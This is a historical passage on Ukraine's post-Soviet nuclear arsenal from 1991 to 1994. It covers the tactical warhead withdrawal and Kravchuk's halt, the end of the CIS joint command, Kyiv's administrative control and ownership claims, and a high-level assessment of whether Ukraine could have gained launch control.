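On 9 April 1992 the Rada passed a resolution that claimed Ukraine's right to control the non-use of the weapons on its territory and repeated that Ukraine would not use, possess or make nuclear weapons (Skootsky 1995, *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*). The deputies therefore wanted the power to prevent a launch but not to order one. The resolution did not change the launch system, however. A year later the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that special lines still connected Moscow to computers inside the missiles in Ukraine and that Russia could launch them at the push of a button.

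There were cruder ways to prevent a launch, such as parking a truck on the roof of a silo, as De Andreis and Calogero suggest. This might have worked in a slow political crisis, when Ukraine had days to reach all 176 silos, but would hardly have worked against an order that came without warning. Ukraine's access to the silos, rather than the Minsk agreement, therefore gave the veto some physical basis, though a weak one.

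### The withdrawals before 1992

The Soviet army began withdrawing tactical weapons well before the Almaty meeting. According to De Andreis and Calogero, it removed about 3,000 warheads from Eastern Europe, finishing in Hungary in mid-1989, in Poland and Czechoslovakia in the first half of 1990, and in East Germany in August 1991.

The operation inside the Soviet Union was secret, and its dates are less certain. Viktor Esin, a former senior staff officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Budjeryn that withdrawals from the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus began in the late 1980s. De Andreis and Calogero believe that the weapons had left Armenia and Azerbaijan well before the August coup attempt, because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and that those in the Baltic republics left just after it. Both accounts could be true if the army started in the late 1980s and took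 several years to finish.

Two announcements in the autumn of 1991 made the policy public. On 27 September Bush said that the United States would withdraw nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons from service and destroy many of them, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev agreed on 5 October. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. He would move most other tactical weapons to central storage and destroy only some of those. Budjeryn observes that the exchange gave Moscow political cover to continue the policy if the republics objected. The two presidents made these promises without signing a treaty, so neither country gained a right to inspect what the other did.

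Ukrainian leaders had already begun to object. In September 1991 Kravchuk, then the speaker of parliament, said that Ukraine opposed moving nuclear weapons from one republic to another. At the end of October his foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, said that Ukraine wanted the weapons destroyed as well as moved, with "full guarantees" that nobody would use them in the meantime.

### Kravchuk's suspension

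The withdrawal from Ukraine went quickly at first. Skootsky records that on 6 February 1992 Kravchuk said about half of the country's 2,200 tactical weapons had gone to Russia. Three weeks later General Sergei Zelentsov, who was in charge of the transfers, said that Russia wanted to finish in May instead of July. He put the total for all the republics at about 6,500 warheads.

Kravchuk then stopped the shipments. Budjeryn dates the order to 12 March and Skootsky to 13 March. CIS officials meeting in Moscow on 6 and 7 March described the withdrawal from Ukraine as half complete, as Kravchuk had a month earlier, so shipments may have slowed or stopped before the order.

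Kravchuk said publicly that Ukraine had received no adequate assurance that Russia would destroy the weapons. The complaint was consistent with what Zlenko had said in October and with the promise of joint control in the Almaty agreement. Belarus raised a similar concern, although it had far better relations with Moscow and no obvious reason to invent a grievance. On 14 March its acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, said his government was worried because it had little information about where or how Russia was destroying the weapons.

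The timing suggests that Kravchuk also halted the withdrawal because of a wider dispute over who commanded the troops in Ukraine. Ukraine was trying to build its own army out of Soviet units whose officers had sworn loyalty to Moscow. The CIS's Minsk definition of "strategic" forces included airborne troops, air defence and military intelligence, so the joint command could claim much more than the missile bases. Early in 1992, crews loyal to Moscow flew six Su-24 bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia. Budjeryn presents the halt, together with Kravchuk's move to establish administrative control over the strategic forces, as his response to this incident. On this account, he could withhold the tactical weapons as leverage in the dispute.

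Some Ukrainian officers did not want the weapons to leave at all. In an interview for *‘The Russians Worked Fast’* (Shurkhalo, 2025), Oleksandr Skipalskiy, a former head of military intelligence, says that his service wrote a report against the transfer and that he watched Yevhen Marchuk, who led the security service, put it in a folder to take to the president. Skipalskiy believes Russia was determined to remove the tactical warheads because they were the simplest to keep, lasting decades in storage with little care. He says the shipments stopped for two weeks and then resumed without explanation. The publicly announced halt lasted about five weeks, so either he misremembers or he is describing an earlier pause. He was also speaking more than thirty years after the events, while Ukraine was at war with Russia. His account is good evidence of opposition inside the Ukrainian government, but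 weaker evidence of why Kravchuk acted.

Kyiv could interrupt the withdrawal because the warheads had to cross Ukrainian territory. It could not control a launch, which Moscow could order by cable. In 1993 Yuri Kostenko, a Ukrainian minister who led the parliament's working group on START, told the Los Angeles Times that Russia had the launch button but could not remove the remaining weapons "without military force".

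### The April agreement and the last shipments

The halt alarmed Western governments, which feared theft among other things. Rumours were already circulating that tactical warheads from Kazakhstan had reached Iran, though Zelentsov denied them on 17 March. Britain offered Russia armoured vehicles and 250 containers for moving dismantled warheads. Baker put heavy pressure on Ukraine, and in mid-April Kravchuk's government agreed to resume the shipments.

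Kravchuk and Yeltsin signed a new agreement on 16 April, according to Skootsky. Yuri Dubinin, who later led the Russian delegation in talks with Ukraine, gives the date as 18 April in his memoir for Russia in Global Affairs. The agreement set out procedures for moving the weapons to sites in Russia, where Russian specialists would dismantle them. Ukraine also asked to follow each step of the process, which would have given it the assurance that Kravchuk said was missing if Russia had fully allowed it. Dubinin, however, thought the agreement had settled that dismantling would take place in Russia, and he accused Ukraine of breaking its word when Kostenko reopened the question for strategic warheads in 1993.

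The last tactical weapons left Ukraine on 5 May 1992, almost two months before the deadline. They included bombs, torpedoes, anti-aircraft missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles. If about half of the 2,200 were still in Ukraine when the halt ended, the Russian crews moved nearly sixty a day. Skipalskiy remembers them working "fast and around the clock", but the rate is so high that more weapons may have left before the halt than either government had announced.

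The withdrawal met some local resistance. Skipalskiy says that civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large storage base, called the removal a mistake, and that a similar confrontation took place at Sambir, also in western Ukraine. The soldiers at the depots kept loading. Some of them were still in a chain of command that led to Moscow, and when their superiors told them Kyiv had approved the transfer, they obeyed.

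### Whether Russia destroyed the weapons

Ukrainian observers never saw the destruction, according to Skipalskiy. He told Shurkhalo that Russian officials showed them a building, said it was the processing facility and let nobody inside. If he is right, Ukraine could confirm that the weapons had left but not that they had been destroyed, which was the part of the bargain Kravchuk had stopped the shipments to secure.

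In December 1991, before the dispute began, the Russian official Zelentsov said that every Soviet warhead and its main components had serial numbers, so army inspectors could follow each one from the factory to its dismantling. Such records could have answered the Ukrainian complaint if Russia had shared them, but Zelentsov was describing the army's own inspections. Russia had a legitimate reason to keep visitors away from the dismantling itself, because anyone who watches a warhead being dismantled can learn how it works, and Russia had promised under the NPT not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. It could still have let observers count the sealed containers entering the plant and check what came out.

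The United States had pressed for the transfer mainly to put the weapons under one government, and it achieved this when they reached Russia. American officials could not say how many of them Russia then destroyed. In September 1994 John Deutch, the deputy defence secretary, estimated that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 non-strategic warheads. The Soviet Union had kept about 15,000 in service three years earlier, so Russia might have eliminated between 2,000 and 9,000. De Andreis and Calogero could not tell whether the high end of Deutch's estimate reflected slow dismantling or a wish to keep the weapons.

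This means that Ukraine handed over the tactical weapons on trust, though it does not prove that Russia kept them. The experience helps to explain why Ukraine's negotiators were much more demanding about the strategic warheads.

### The end of the joint command

The joint command had problems from its first months. Ukraine had joined it but stayed out of the other CIS security arrangements, because many members of the Rada thought collective defence with Russia would bring the country back under Moscow's control. After Kravchuk's decree of April 1992, the missile troops in Ukraine received pay and housing from Kyiv but operational orders from Moscow. Dubinin writes that Ukraine's strategic units never belonged to the CIS forces, which is hard to reconcile with the Minsk agreement, because it explicitly put the weapons in Ukraine under the joint command.

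The arrangement also caused difficulty for Moscow. The CIS had created a Strategic Deterrent Force, which put the land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers under one commander. For a time, that commander had one of the three nuclear briefcases, and the commander-in-chief of the CIS forces had another. Both men were Russian, but De Andreis and Calogero note that it was unclear whether they answered to Yeltsin or to the CIS heads of state together. In a crisis, two of the three people involved in authorising a launch could have claimed to serve the CIS, which was not a state under its own founding declaration.

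Russia ended the joint military command's control of nuclear weapons on 15 June 1993, when the command closed. The other CIS members had approved draft agreements that would have left the command in control. Pavel Grachev, the Russian defence minister, rejected them, arguing that a body that was not a state "cannot have the right to control and use nuclear weapons". Russia abolished the Strategic Deterrent Force and restored the separate Strategic Rocket Forces.

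The three briefcases were now held by President Yeltsin, Defense Minister Grachev and the chief of the Russian General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, the same three posts as under Gorbachev. The General Staff still held the enabling codes. Operational control had stayed in Moscow throughout, but the people who exercised it now answered only to the Russian government, even though strategic missiles remained in their silos in Ukraine.

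## Ukraine's administrative control and ownership claim

By the time Russia closed the joint command in June 1993, Ukraine had been running the strategic units on its soil for more than a year. Ukrainian officials called this **administrative control**, meaning that Kyiv managed the units in everything except launch command. They also claimed **ownership**, arguing that Ukraine, as a successor of the Soviet Union, owned the weapons on its territory or their components and deserved compensation for giving them up. Neither let Ukraine launch the missiles, but together they made it very hard for anyone to remove them without its agreement.

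### From the August votes to the April decree

On 24 August 1991, the Rada declared Ukraine's independence, voted to take authority over every military unit in the country, and ordered the creation of a defence ministry and a national army. In September it also claimed the Soviet property on Ukrainian territory.

The votes were difficult to put into effect. About 750,000 Soviet troops sworn to the Soviet Union were in Ukraine. Some 30,000 of them worked with the silo missiles of the 43rd Rocket Army, while the 46th Air Army had the strategic bombers. Ukraine could neither send all these people and missiles to Russia immediately nor command them. The joint command set up in December 1991 offered a way around the problem, but Ukrainian leaders regarded it as temporary because it left part of the army in Ukraine under Moscow's control.

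The flight of six Su-24M bombers to Russia on 13 February 1992 showed how little the votes had changed. The crews left the Starokostiantyniv air base in western Ukraine for Belarus, supposedly for a training exercise, then flew on to Russia and never came back (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017, *Interpreting the Bomb*). The Su-24 was a shorter-range bomber that START did not cover, so Ukraine lost no strategic weapons. But Kyiv could not keep the aircraft once their crews had decided to leave, even though the Rada had claimed them and the base was on Ukrainian soil. The crews of the strategic bombers at Uzyn and Pryluky could have done the same.

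According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, Kravchuk halted the withdrawals of tactical weapons on 23 February, ten days after the flight and more than two weeks before he announced the halt. The dispute then moved to Crimea, the base of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet. On 3 and 4 April the Russian vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, visited Sevastopol, told the sailors that the fleet would always be Russian and spoke in favour of Crimea's secession from Ukraine.

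Kravchuk responded on 5 April with the decree "On Urgent Measures regarding the Establishment of the Armed Forces of Ukraine". He ordered that a Ukrainian navy be formed out of the Black Sea Fleet and that Ukraine take "direct" control over the military units in Ukraine and "administrative" control over the strategic forces. In a telegram to the other CIS leaders, he blamed Shaposhnikov and Russian politicians for interfering in Ukraine's affairs. Two days later Yeltsin claimed the whole fleet for Russia.

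The nuclear units were therefore part of a larger struggle over the army and navy. In the decree, Kravchuk claimed direct control over ordinary troops but only administrative control over the strategic forces, which left their operational command where the Minsk agreement had put it. Officials in Moscow took the decree, together with the halt to the withdrawals, as a sign that Ukraine might try to keep nuclear weapons, though the decree's wording does not support this.

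### Who did what

Under the decree, the Defence Ministry set up the Centre for Administrative Control of the Strategic Nuclear Forces. Budjeryn describes the Centre as "ostensibly" responsible for everything the strategic units did apart from command and control. The qualification is justified, because in several areas Kyiv depended on Russian specialists or on officers who had risen under Soviet command. In 1992 and 1993 the work divided roughly as follows:

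| Function | Kyiv's part | Moscow's part |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, housing and supplies | Provided them from spring 1992 | Little or none |
| Appointments | Administered the units but kept senior officers from the Soviet period | Had put those officers in their posts |
| Guarding | Supplied the guards, more and more of them under a Ukrainian oath | Still had the loyalty of some officers |
| Warhead storage | Took over the bomber weapons in 1992 and the central depots in 1993 | Had run storage from a single centre until then |
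| Warhead maintenance | Controlled access to the sites | Supplied the specialists and parts |
| Missile maintenance | Had the factory that built the SS-24 | Had the factory that built the SS-19 |
| Communications | Had a telephone line to the missile army's headquarters | Ran the lines that carried launch orders |
| Launch | Had a promise of consultation | Held launch authority and the codes |

Appointments are the least clear of these. The Defence Ministry gave orders to the commander of the 43rd Rocket Army, and administering a unit would normally include personnel matters. But Kyiv inherited commanders who were already in place. General Mykola Filatov, for example, led the missile division at Pervomaysk from 1990 to 1994, starting before independence and staying for more than two years afterwards.

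Maintenance caused the most trouble. Nuclear warheads need regular servicing, and the factories that had made them were all in Russia. Dubinin (2018) complains in *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* that the April decree threw this work into confusion and that the rules on who could approach the warheads became increasingly vague. Dubinin was Russia's negotiator and not a neutral source, but a Ukrainian document supports part of his complaint. In December 1992, eight months after the decree, Kravchuk was still instructing the Defence Ministry to begin talks with Russia and the joint command on the technical operation and physical safety of the weapons. He gave the instruction in a presidential directive, *On Measures to Ensure the Implementation of the Nuclear Policy of Ukraine* (1992), which he did not intend for publication.

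Ukraine's Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-18s that formed a large part of Russia's own missile force, and Russia relied on it to service them. On 2 April 1992, three days before the decree, Kravchuk discussed nuclear policy with ministers and scientists at a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer at the bureau attached to Pivdenmash, proposed a trade in which Ukraine would service Russia's missiles and Russia would service the warheads in Ukraine.

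A year later each government was withholding its side of this trade. In *On a comprehensive solution for a wide range of issues* (1993), a briefing for talks with the Russian prime minister, the Ukrainian Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that Russia would supply the parts that kept the warheads safe only if Ukraine accepted the Russian position on ownership. The ministry also advised signing an agreement on missile servicing only "in a package" with one on warheads. Dubinin blames Kyiv alone for the deadlock and says Russia wanted to keep nuclear safety out of the bargaining. The Ukrainian version is more convincing because the ministry admitted using the tactic itself, in a paper meant for colleagues.

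Ukraine had more to lose from the deadlock because warheads that missed their servicing there endangered Ukrainians, while a missile in Russia that missed its servicing might stop working. The SS-19s added to the risk because they ran on highly toxic liquid fuel. Kravchuk told a Canadian television interviewer in December 1992 that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles" and that the missiles might prove more dangerous than Chernobyl.

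### The oaths

Physical custody depended on whether the guards answered to Kyiv, so their oaths mattered. Kyiv won them over gradually, starting with the bomber bases and the lower ranks:

- **By mid-1992:** the strategic bomber units at Uzyn and Pryluky, and many missile units at Pervomaysk and Khmelnytskyi
- **By mid-1993:** the guards at the four central warhead depots, known as "Object S" sites
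- **Early 1994:** the top commanders of the missile forces, who had kept the Soviet oath until then

Budjeryn reconstructed this sequence from interviews with Filatov, with Ukraine's first defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, and with the American diplomat Steven Pifer, and warns that details are sparse. The Russian side gives similar dates. According to Dubinin, two units that looked after the bombers' more than 600 nuclear weapons took the Ukrainian oath in May 1992. On 3 July 1993 the Ukrainian Defence Ministry attached the nuclear depots to the 43rd Rocket Army and told its commander to have the depot staff sworn in. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, which Budjeryn co-wrote, also places the oaths of units with physical custody of warheads in mid-1993.

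On this evidence, Ukraine had physical custody of the bomber weapons from about May 1992 and of the warheads in the central depots from about July 1993. Custody of the warheads already mounted on missiles is harder to date because not everyone in the missile units had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. In April 1993 all the soldiers in these units had done so but some of their officers had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button*.

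The bomber oaths worried Russian commanders most. Kolesnikov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, pointed out that both the aircrews and the people who stored their weapons now served Ukraine, and argued that this gave Ukraine the ability to use the weapons. He had an interest in raising the alarm, and the cruise missiles had coded locks, but he was right that the custodians' loyalty mattered more at the bomber bases than at the silos. The aircrews' oaths also made the bombers less likely to be flown to Russia, as the Su-24s had been.

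### Paid by Kyiv and commanded from Moscow

In early 1993, an officer in a missile regiment near Pervomaysk got his or her pay and flat from the Ukrainian government but took orders about the missiles from Moscow. The officer might have sworn loyalty to Ukraine or might still have been under oath to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. On most days this did not matter, because both governments wanted the officer to guard and maintain the missiles.

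The two loyalties would conflict only if the governments gave different orders. Loyalty to Kyiv was very useful for keeping weapons in Ukraine but much less useful for preventing their launch. If Moscow ordered the regiment to put its warheads on a train without Kyiv's agreement, an officer loyal to Ukraine could refuse, and the warheads would stay where they were. The officer could also refuse to take part in a launch, but Moscow might be able to fire the missile by remote command. If Kyiv sent technicians to alter the launch equipment, the officer would have to choose between letting them in and obeying Moscow's rules.

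Ukraine's veto over missile launches depended on General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the 43rd Rocket Army but had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow had agreed to send launch orders through his headquarters in Vinnytsia instead of straight to the silos, and that the commander there would telephone Kravchuk for approval before passing an order on. Kravchuk had described a similar procedure in September 1992, in which he and Mikhtyuk would exchange codes. But Ukraine never got the blocking button it wanted, and nothing physically prevented Mikhtyuk from ignoring the president's answer. Mikhtyuk was apparently still under the Soviet oath in July 1993, when the Defence Ministry told him to swear in the depot staff.

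The procedure also depended on Moscow using the route through Vinnytsia, although the General Staff had several backup channels. Yeltsin may not have intended to consult anyone. In January 1992 Nazarbaev told the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing the Russian president to authorise a nuclear strike in an emergency without asking the other CIS leaders. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who found this in the Kazakh minutes of the meeting, treat it as an allegation because nobody has published the decree.

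The officers were also concerned about their own future. If the missiles were removed, many of the 30,000 people who worked with them would lose their jobs and perhaps their homes. In December 1992 the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry told foreign governments that finding work for these people was a problem of nuclear safety as well as a social one.

Some generals on both sides would have been content to make the divided arrangement permanent. Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of Ukraine's General Staff, writes in his memoirs that as late as 1994 Boris Gromov, a Russian deputy defence minister, offered to keep the strategic forces in Ukraine under Russian operational control, while Ukraine would keep administrative control and gain the ability to block a launch. Lopata claims that the two defence establishments signed some preliminary documents before the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry stopped the plan.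 The ministry objected that joint operation would require a military alliance with Russia, which Ukraine had been trying to avoid since 1990.

### The December 1992 memorandum

The ownership claim came before administrative control. In September 1991, after Yeltsin suggested moving all Soviet nuclear weapons to Russia, Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the national-democratic movement Rukh, replied that Ukraine was as much an heir to Soviet property as Russia was. Chornovil still wanted Ukraine to disarm, but through treaties between equals. Budjeryn therefore argues in *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* that the claim began mainly as a demand for equality with Russia and only later became a way to seek money and security guarantees.

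The government set out the claim formally on 11 December 1992. Several embassies in Kyiv had questioned whether Ukraine would keep its promise to join the NPT, and some had warned that their governments might cut off economic cooperation. The Ukrainian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Memorandum of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine* (1992) was the reply to all of them. Its argument had four steps:

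1. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were equal successors of the Soviet Union, so each had the right to be considered a nuclear state when the union collapsed.
2. The four states had placed the weapons under the CIS joint command.
3. Ukraine did not want to possess nuclear weapons, so it had avoided acquiring control over them, in line with Article II of the NPT.
4. Ukraine nevertheless had property rights in all the components of the warheads, including those of the tactical weapons it had already sent to Russia.

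The argument depends on separating ownership from control. Article II forbids non-nuclear members from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them. The ministry reasoned that Ukraine could own the uranium and plutonium inside a warhead without breaking this rule, as long as it did not try to gain the power to use the warhead.

Ukraine therefore asked for fair compensation for the material in the tactical weapons, and said that if it received this, it would agree to let Russia dismantle the strategic warheads too. The ministry complained that Ukraine faced the cost of eliminating an arsenal it had never asked for, and that it had received "not a cent" from other countries.

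The ministry also wrote that Ukraine was already monitoring the dismantling of tactical warheads at Russian sites. This is hard to reconcile with Skipalskiy's recollection that Russian officials let no Ukrainian into the building. The ministry wanted to reassure foreign governments and may have described limited visits as full inspection.

### Kravchuk's claim and Kostenko's

Ukrainian politicians agreed that Ukraine owned the weapons but disagreed about what this implied. Kravchuk treated ownership as grounds for compensation. He had been a senior Communist official in Ukraine at the time of the Chernobyl disaster and strongly opposed nuclear weapons. He also doubted that Ukraine could keep them safe without Russian help. The ownership claim let him disarm while telling the Rada that Ukraine had not given the weapons away for nothing.

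Russia was willing to pay for the strategic warheads from the start. At the first round of talks, at Irpin near Kyiv in January 1993, Dubinin offered fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations equal in value to the material in the warheads, minus Russia's costs. In April Yeltsin repeated that he would discuss compensation, but as a gesture of goodwill, not an entitlement. Two practical differences remained. Russia refused to discuss payment for the tactical weapons, which it already had, and it insisted that the strategic forces in Ukraine should come under Russian jurisdiction.

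Jurisdiction may have mattered as much to Kyiv as compensation. If Russia owned the missiles, the units that operated them would become Russian forces on Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine would have wasted a year of paying, housing and swearing in the troops. In its March 1993 briefing, the Ukrainian Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed two requirements for any settlement: compensation for both kinds of warhead, and no Russian jurisdiction over troops or facilities in Ukraine. Serhij Semenets, a member of the Rada's disarmament commission, said of the second requirement, "If they cannot be Ukrainian weapons, then they become Russian weapons."

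Kostenko wanted more from ownership than Kravchuk did. An engineer by training, he was environment minister and a leader of Rukh. He argued that Ukraine was already a nuclear state and should keep some of its weapons as a political hedge until it found another way to protect itself from Russia. At the Atlantic Council in Washington in September 1992 he called Ukraine a "temporary nuclear power". He also set out what the Rada would want before it voted on START:

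- recognition that Ukraine owned the weapons
- a firm American commitment to help pay for disarmament
- the return of the uranium and plutonium from the warheads, for Ukraine to use or sell
- strong security guarantees from the nuclear powers

Kostenko and his allies most wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s for a time, which were newer than the SS-19s and came from a Ukrainian factory. Dmytro Pavlychko, a poet who chaired the Rada's foreign relations committee, argued that Ukraine should remain an owner of nuclear weapons for as long as possible. Leonid Kuchma, the prime minister and a former director of Pivdenmash, also spoke in favour of keeping the SS-24s for a time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, 162 politicians signed a statement in late April 1993 with 13 conditions for ratifying START.

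Even so, this group did not call for a permanent nuclear force. Kostenko has always maintained that such a force was never considered as a long-term option, and only General Volodymyr Tolubko openly argued for a deterrent. Budjeryn finds no sign that Kostenko, Pavlychko or Kuchma thought of the missiles in military terms. But a hedge works only if other governments believe that the state might keep the weapons, so Kostenko's position was bound to look more threatening in Moscow than in Kyiv.

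### Russia's objection

In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, a senior member of the Russian parliament, wrote in a letter that Ukrainian leaders wanted everything on their territory except the nuclear warheads. But a year later Dubinin and his Russian colleagues thought Ukraine was trying to become a nuclear power by claiming to own the weapons.

Dubinin saw the December memorandum as a trick of wording. The NPT concerns "nuclear weapons" and "other nuclear explosive devices", and the ministry had avoided both terms when it described what Ukraine owned. But anyone who owns all the components of a warhead has everything needed for a nuclear weapon. At Irpin, Kostenko openly claimed the right to own the nuclear munitions. Dubinin answered that Russia could not accept this without breaking its own commitments under the NPT. The Ukrainian delegation asked the Russians not to make Kostenko's statement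 public, but did not withdraw it.

The Russian government later added that Ukraine was setting a precedent for other countries close to having nuclear weapons. Kolesnikov accused Ukraine of "crawling toward nuclear status".

Owning every part of a warhead but not the whole made little sense, since the warheads were complete and mounted on missiles. But Ukraine could reasonably answer that the NPT was mainly concerned with control, which it had expressly said it did not want. Other governments had also accepted Ukraine as a successor to the Soviet Union's conventional forces. Budjeryn calls Ukraine's position "legal possession without operational control" and concludes that it fell between the NPT's nuclear and non-nuclear categories, so Ukraine could maintain it only by staying outside the treaty.

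Russia's objection was therefore much stronger against Kostenko's version of ownership than against Kravchuk's. Kostenko's plan to keep 46 missiles until Ukraine's security improved came close to seeking nuclear status, while Kravchuk claimed the weapons as property in order to sell them. Russia had trouble telling which version it faced because Kostenko led the Kravchuk government's delegation. Dubinin admits that his team could not work out whether Ukraine wanted to become a nuclear state or just get the best price.

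Later events suggest that the government mostly wanted a better deal. When the two sides agreed on fuel as compensation in August 1993, the Ukrainian negotiators stopped mentioning ownership, according to Dubinin. The Rada, which had declared Ukraine the owner of the nuclear weapons in July, maintained its claim. In November it ratified START on behalf of Ukraine as "a successor-state of the former USSR", with a clause that made the warheads Ukrainian state property (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993).

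### What Kyiv gained

Administrative control gave Kyiv access to the weapons and a say over who else could reach them. Russia acknowledged this in the warhead servicing agreement it proposed at Irpin, under which Russian specialists would do the work but Ukraine would have to provide suitable conditions for them and security at the sites.

It also let Kyiv delay the warheads' removal. In March 1993 Dubinin's delegation proposed moving the bombers' warheads to Russia by 1 August that year and the missiles' warheads by 1 August 1994. Ukraine did not reply. By Dubinin's account, the strategic warheads left between March 1994 and June 1996, so Russia finished almost two years later than it had proposed, although it controlled the launch system throughout.

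The delay gave Ukraine bargaining power because the United States and Russia both wanted the weapons moved quickly. In March 1993 Russia refused to discuss paying for the tactical weapons, but the settlement of January 1994 covered them. Administrative control contributed to this change, as did American mediation and money. But Ukraine could bargain only because the strategic warheads were still in its silos and depots, under guards who increasingly answered to Kyiv.

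However, Ukraine could not wait indefinitely. While the warheads stayed, it had to pay and house the troops, accept the risk of an accident and rely on Russia for servicing. It also risked nuclear retaliation if Moscow launched the missiles, a danger that administrative control did not remove. In April 1992, Kravchuk asked foreign journalists why Ukrainians should suffer for a decision that was not made in Ukraine.

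## Could Ukraine have gained launch control?

Ukraine could probably have gained operational control of some of the nuclear weapons on its soil within a year or two if Russia had not intervened. Maintaining them would have been much harder. Ukraine had no plant that could rebuild or replace a warhead, and officials in both countries expected the existing ones to wear out within about ten years. The Ukrainian government studied the cost of an independent force but, as far as the published evidence shows, never seriously tried to build one.

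Estimates of the time Ukraine needed range from several months to fifteen years, mainly because they cover different work. A lasting Ukrainian force would have required at least five things:

| Task | What Ukraine had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the locks | Access to the weapons, and firms that had made Soviet control equipment | The release codes |
| Retargeting | A designer of missile guidance systems | Satellites for targeting data, and a modern missile that could reach Moscow |
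| Maintaining the warheads | Depots and guards | Specialists, parts and repair plants |
| Replacing ageing parts | A missile factory and uranium mines | Uranium enrichment and warhead production |
| Surviving Russia's reaction | A large army | Early warning, a nuclear ally and its own supply of reactor fuel |

### Getting past the locks

Some of the companies that had built the Soviet control system were in Ukraine. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, the Monolit plant in Kharkiv had made command hardware for Soviet ICBMs, including devices that blocked unauthorised access, and could have tried to adapt existing systems to control the SS-24s. Khartron, also in Kharkiv, had built guidance systems for the SS-18.

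Khartron's director, Yakiv Aizenberg, confirmed in April 1992 that Ukraine could not add a blocking button without Russia's consent. The button had to work inside a system that Moscow was still running. This does not prove that a takeover was impossible, because a takeover would have meant replacing part of the system and cutting Moscow off from it. That would have been a bigger job but would probably have depended less on Russian help.

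In *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, an article from the summer of 1993, Blair wrote that Ukraine might be able to "rapidly circumvent" the locks if it seized the missile forces intact. He thought the SS-24s would be the easiest missiles to bring under independent control because a Ukrainian factory had built them.

The bomber weapons seemed even easier for Ukraine to take over. They were stored about a mile from the runways, and Blair dismissed the coded locks on the cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But he also reported in 1993 that Russia was thought to have removed guidance components from the cruise missiles. If so, even an unlocked missile might have been unable to steer.

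It is uncertain whether anyone in Ukraine tried to gain launch control. Sinovets and Budjeryn mention claims that the Russian military and the CIA detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in early and mid-1993. They add that these claims are hard to confirm and hard to distinguish from Russian efforts to alarm Western governments. Lopata, the former chief of the General Staff, told them that nobody had asked his staff to prepare options for taking operational control. Engineers could have experimented without the General Staff, but a serious attempt to take over 176 missiles would surely have involved it.

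### Retargeting the missiles

The missiles in Ukraine were aimed at the United States. Blair thought that once Ukraine had bypassed the locks, the only major obstacle left would be programming new sets of targets into the missiles' computers. Ukraine would also have needed satellites to provide geodetic data, the precise measurements of the Earth used to target missiles. Pivdenmash built space rockets, but Ukraine had no site of its own to launch them from.

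The missiles' minimum range was a harder problem. According to Blair's figures, the SS-24 could not hit targets closer than about 2,700 kilometres, so it could not threaten European Russia. The SS-19 was more suitable because the Soviet Union had tested it at about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Moscow from Khmelnytskyi, where 90 of the 130 SS-19s were based.

Yet the Ukrainian politicians who wanted to keep some missiles always asked for the SS-24s. The SS-19s were older, used toxic fuel and would reach the end of their service lives in 1998. Ukraine began taking its first SS-19 regiment out of service in July 1993, at the height of the argument over whether to keep nuclear weapons. A government planning to deter Moscow would have had good reason to keep those missiles as long as it could.

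Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, a recent article that regrets Ukraine's disarmament, accepts that the ICBMs were mostly useless against Russia and treats the bombers' cruise missiles as the real deterrent. Aircraft flying from Ukraine could have reached western Russia easily, and Ukraine had firmer custody of the bombers' weapons than of the ICBM warheads. But the bombers were based at two airfields, Uzyn and Pryluky, whose exact locations Russia knew.

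### Maintaining the warheads

Nuclear warheads deteriorate with age, as Vitaly Kataev, a former senior official in the Soviet military-industrial complex, explained in a September 1994 memorandum, *About Strategic Nuclear Missiles and Other Weapons in Ukraine*. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that helps the warhead work, decays by half in about 12 years and needs replacing. Strongly radioactive americium builds up in the plutonium and makes the warhead increasingly dangerous to handle. Kataev put the permitted life of a Soviet warhead at 12 years.

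The warheads still in Ukraine had left the factory at least five to eight years earlier, and some were already close to the end of their service lives. Even the newest therefore had about seven years left. In February 1993 the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry had similarly told the Rada that the warheads' service lives would end in the next five to ten years. The figure is fairly credible because the two governments agreed on it while disagreeing about almost everything else to do with these weapons.

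Ukraine could not do the necessary work itself. Even emergency maintenance had to take place at the manufacturer's site in Russia, as Dubinin writes in his memoir for *Russia in Global Affairs*. The NPT barred other nuclear states from helping.

Ukraine's main bargaining asset was Russia's dependence on Ukrainian missile engineers. The Dnipropetrovsk missile complex employed 55,000 people, according to Kataev, and had developed most of the land-based missiles still in service in both countries. Pivdenmash serviced Russia's SS-18s and, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn, its SS-25s. They think the two governments could perhaps have settled the maintenance problem to both sides' satisfaction, much as Konyukhov had proposed in April 1992.

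But such a trade would have worked only while Ukraine left launch control with Moscow. Russia might have serviced warheads it still commanded in return for work on its SS-18s, but it would have had little reason to service any that Ukraine had seized and aimed at Russian cities. Mutual dependence helped Ukraine delay disarmament, but it would have been a poor basis for an independent force.

### Replacing ageing parts

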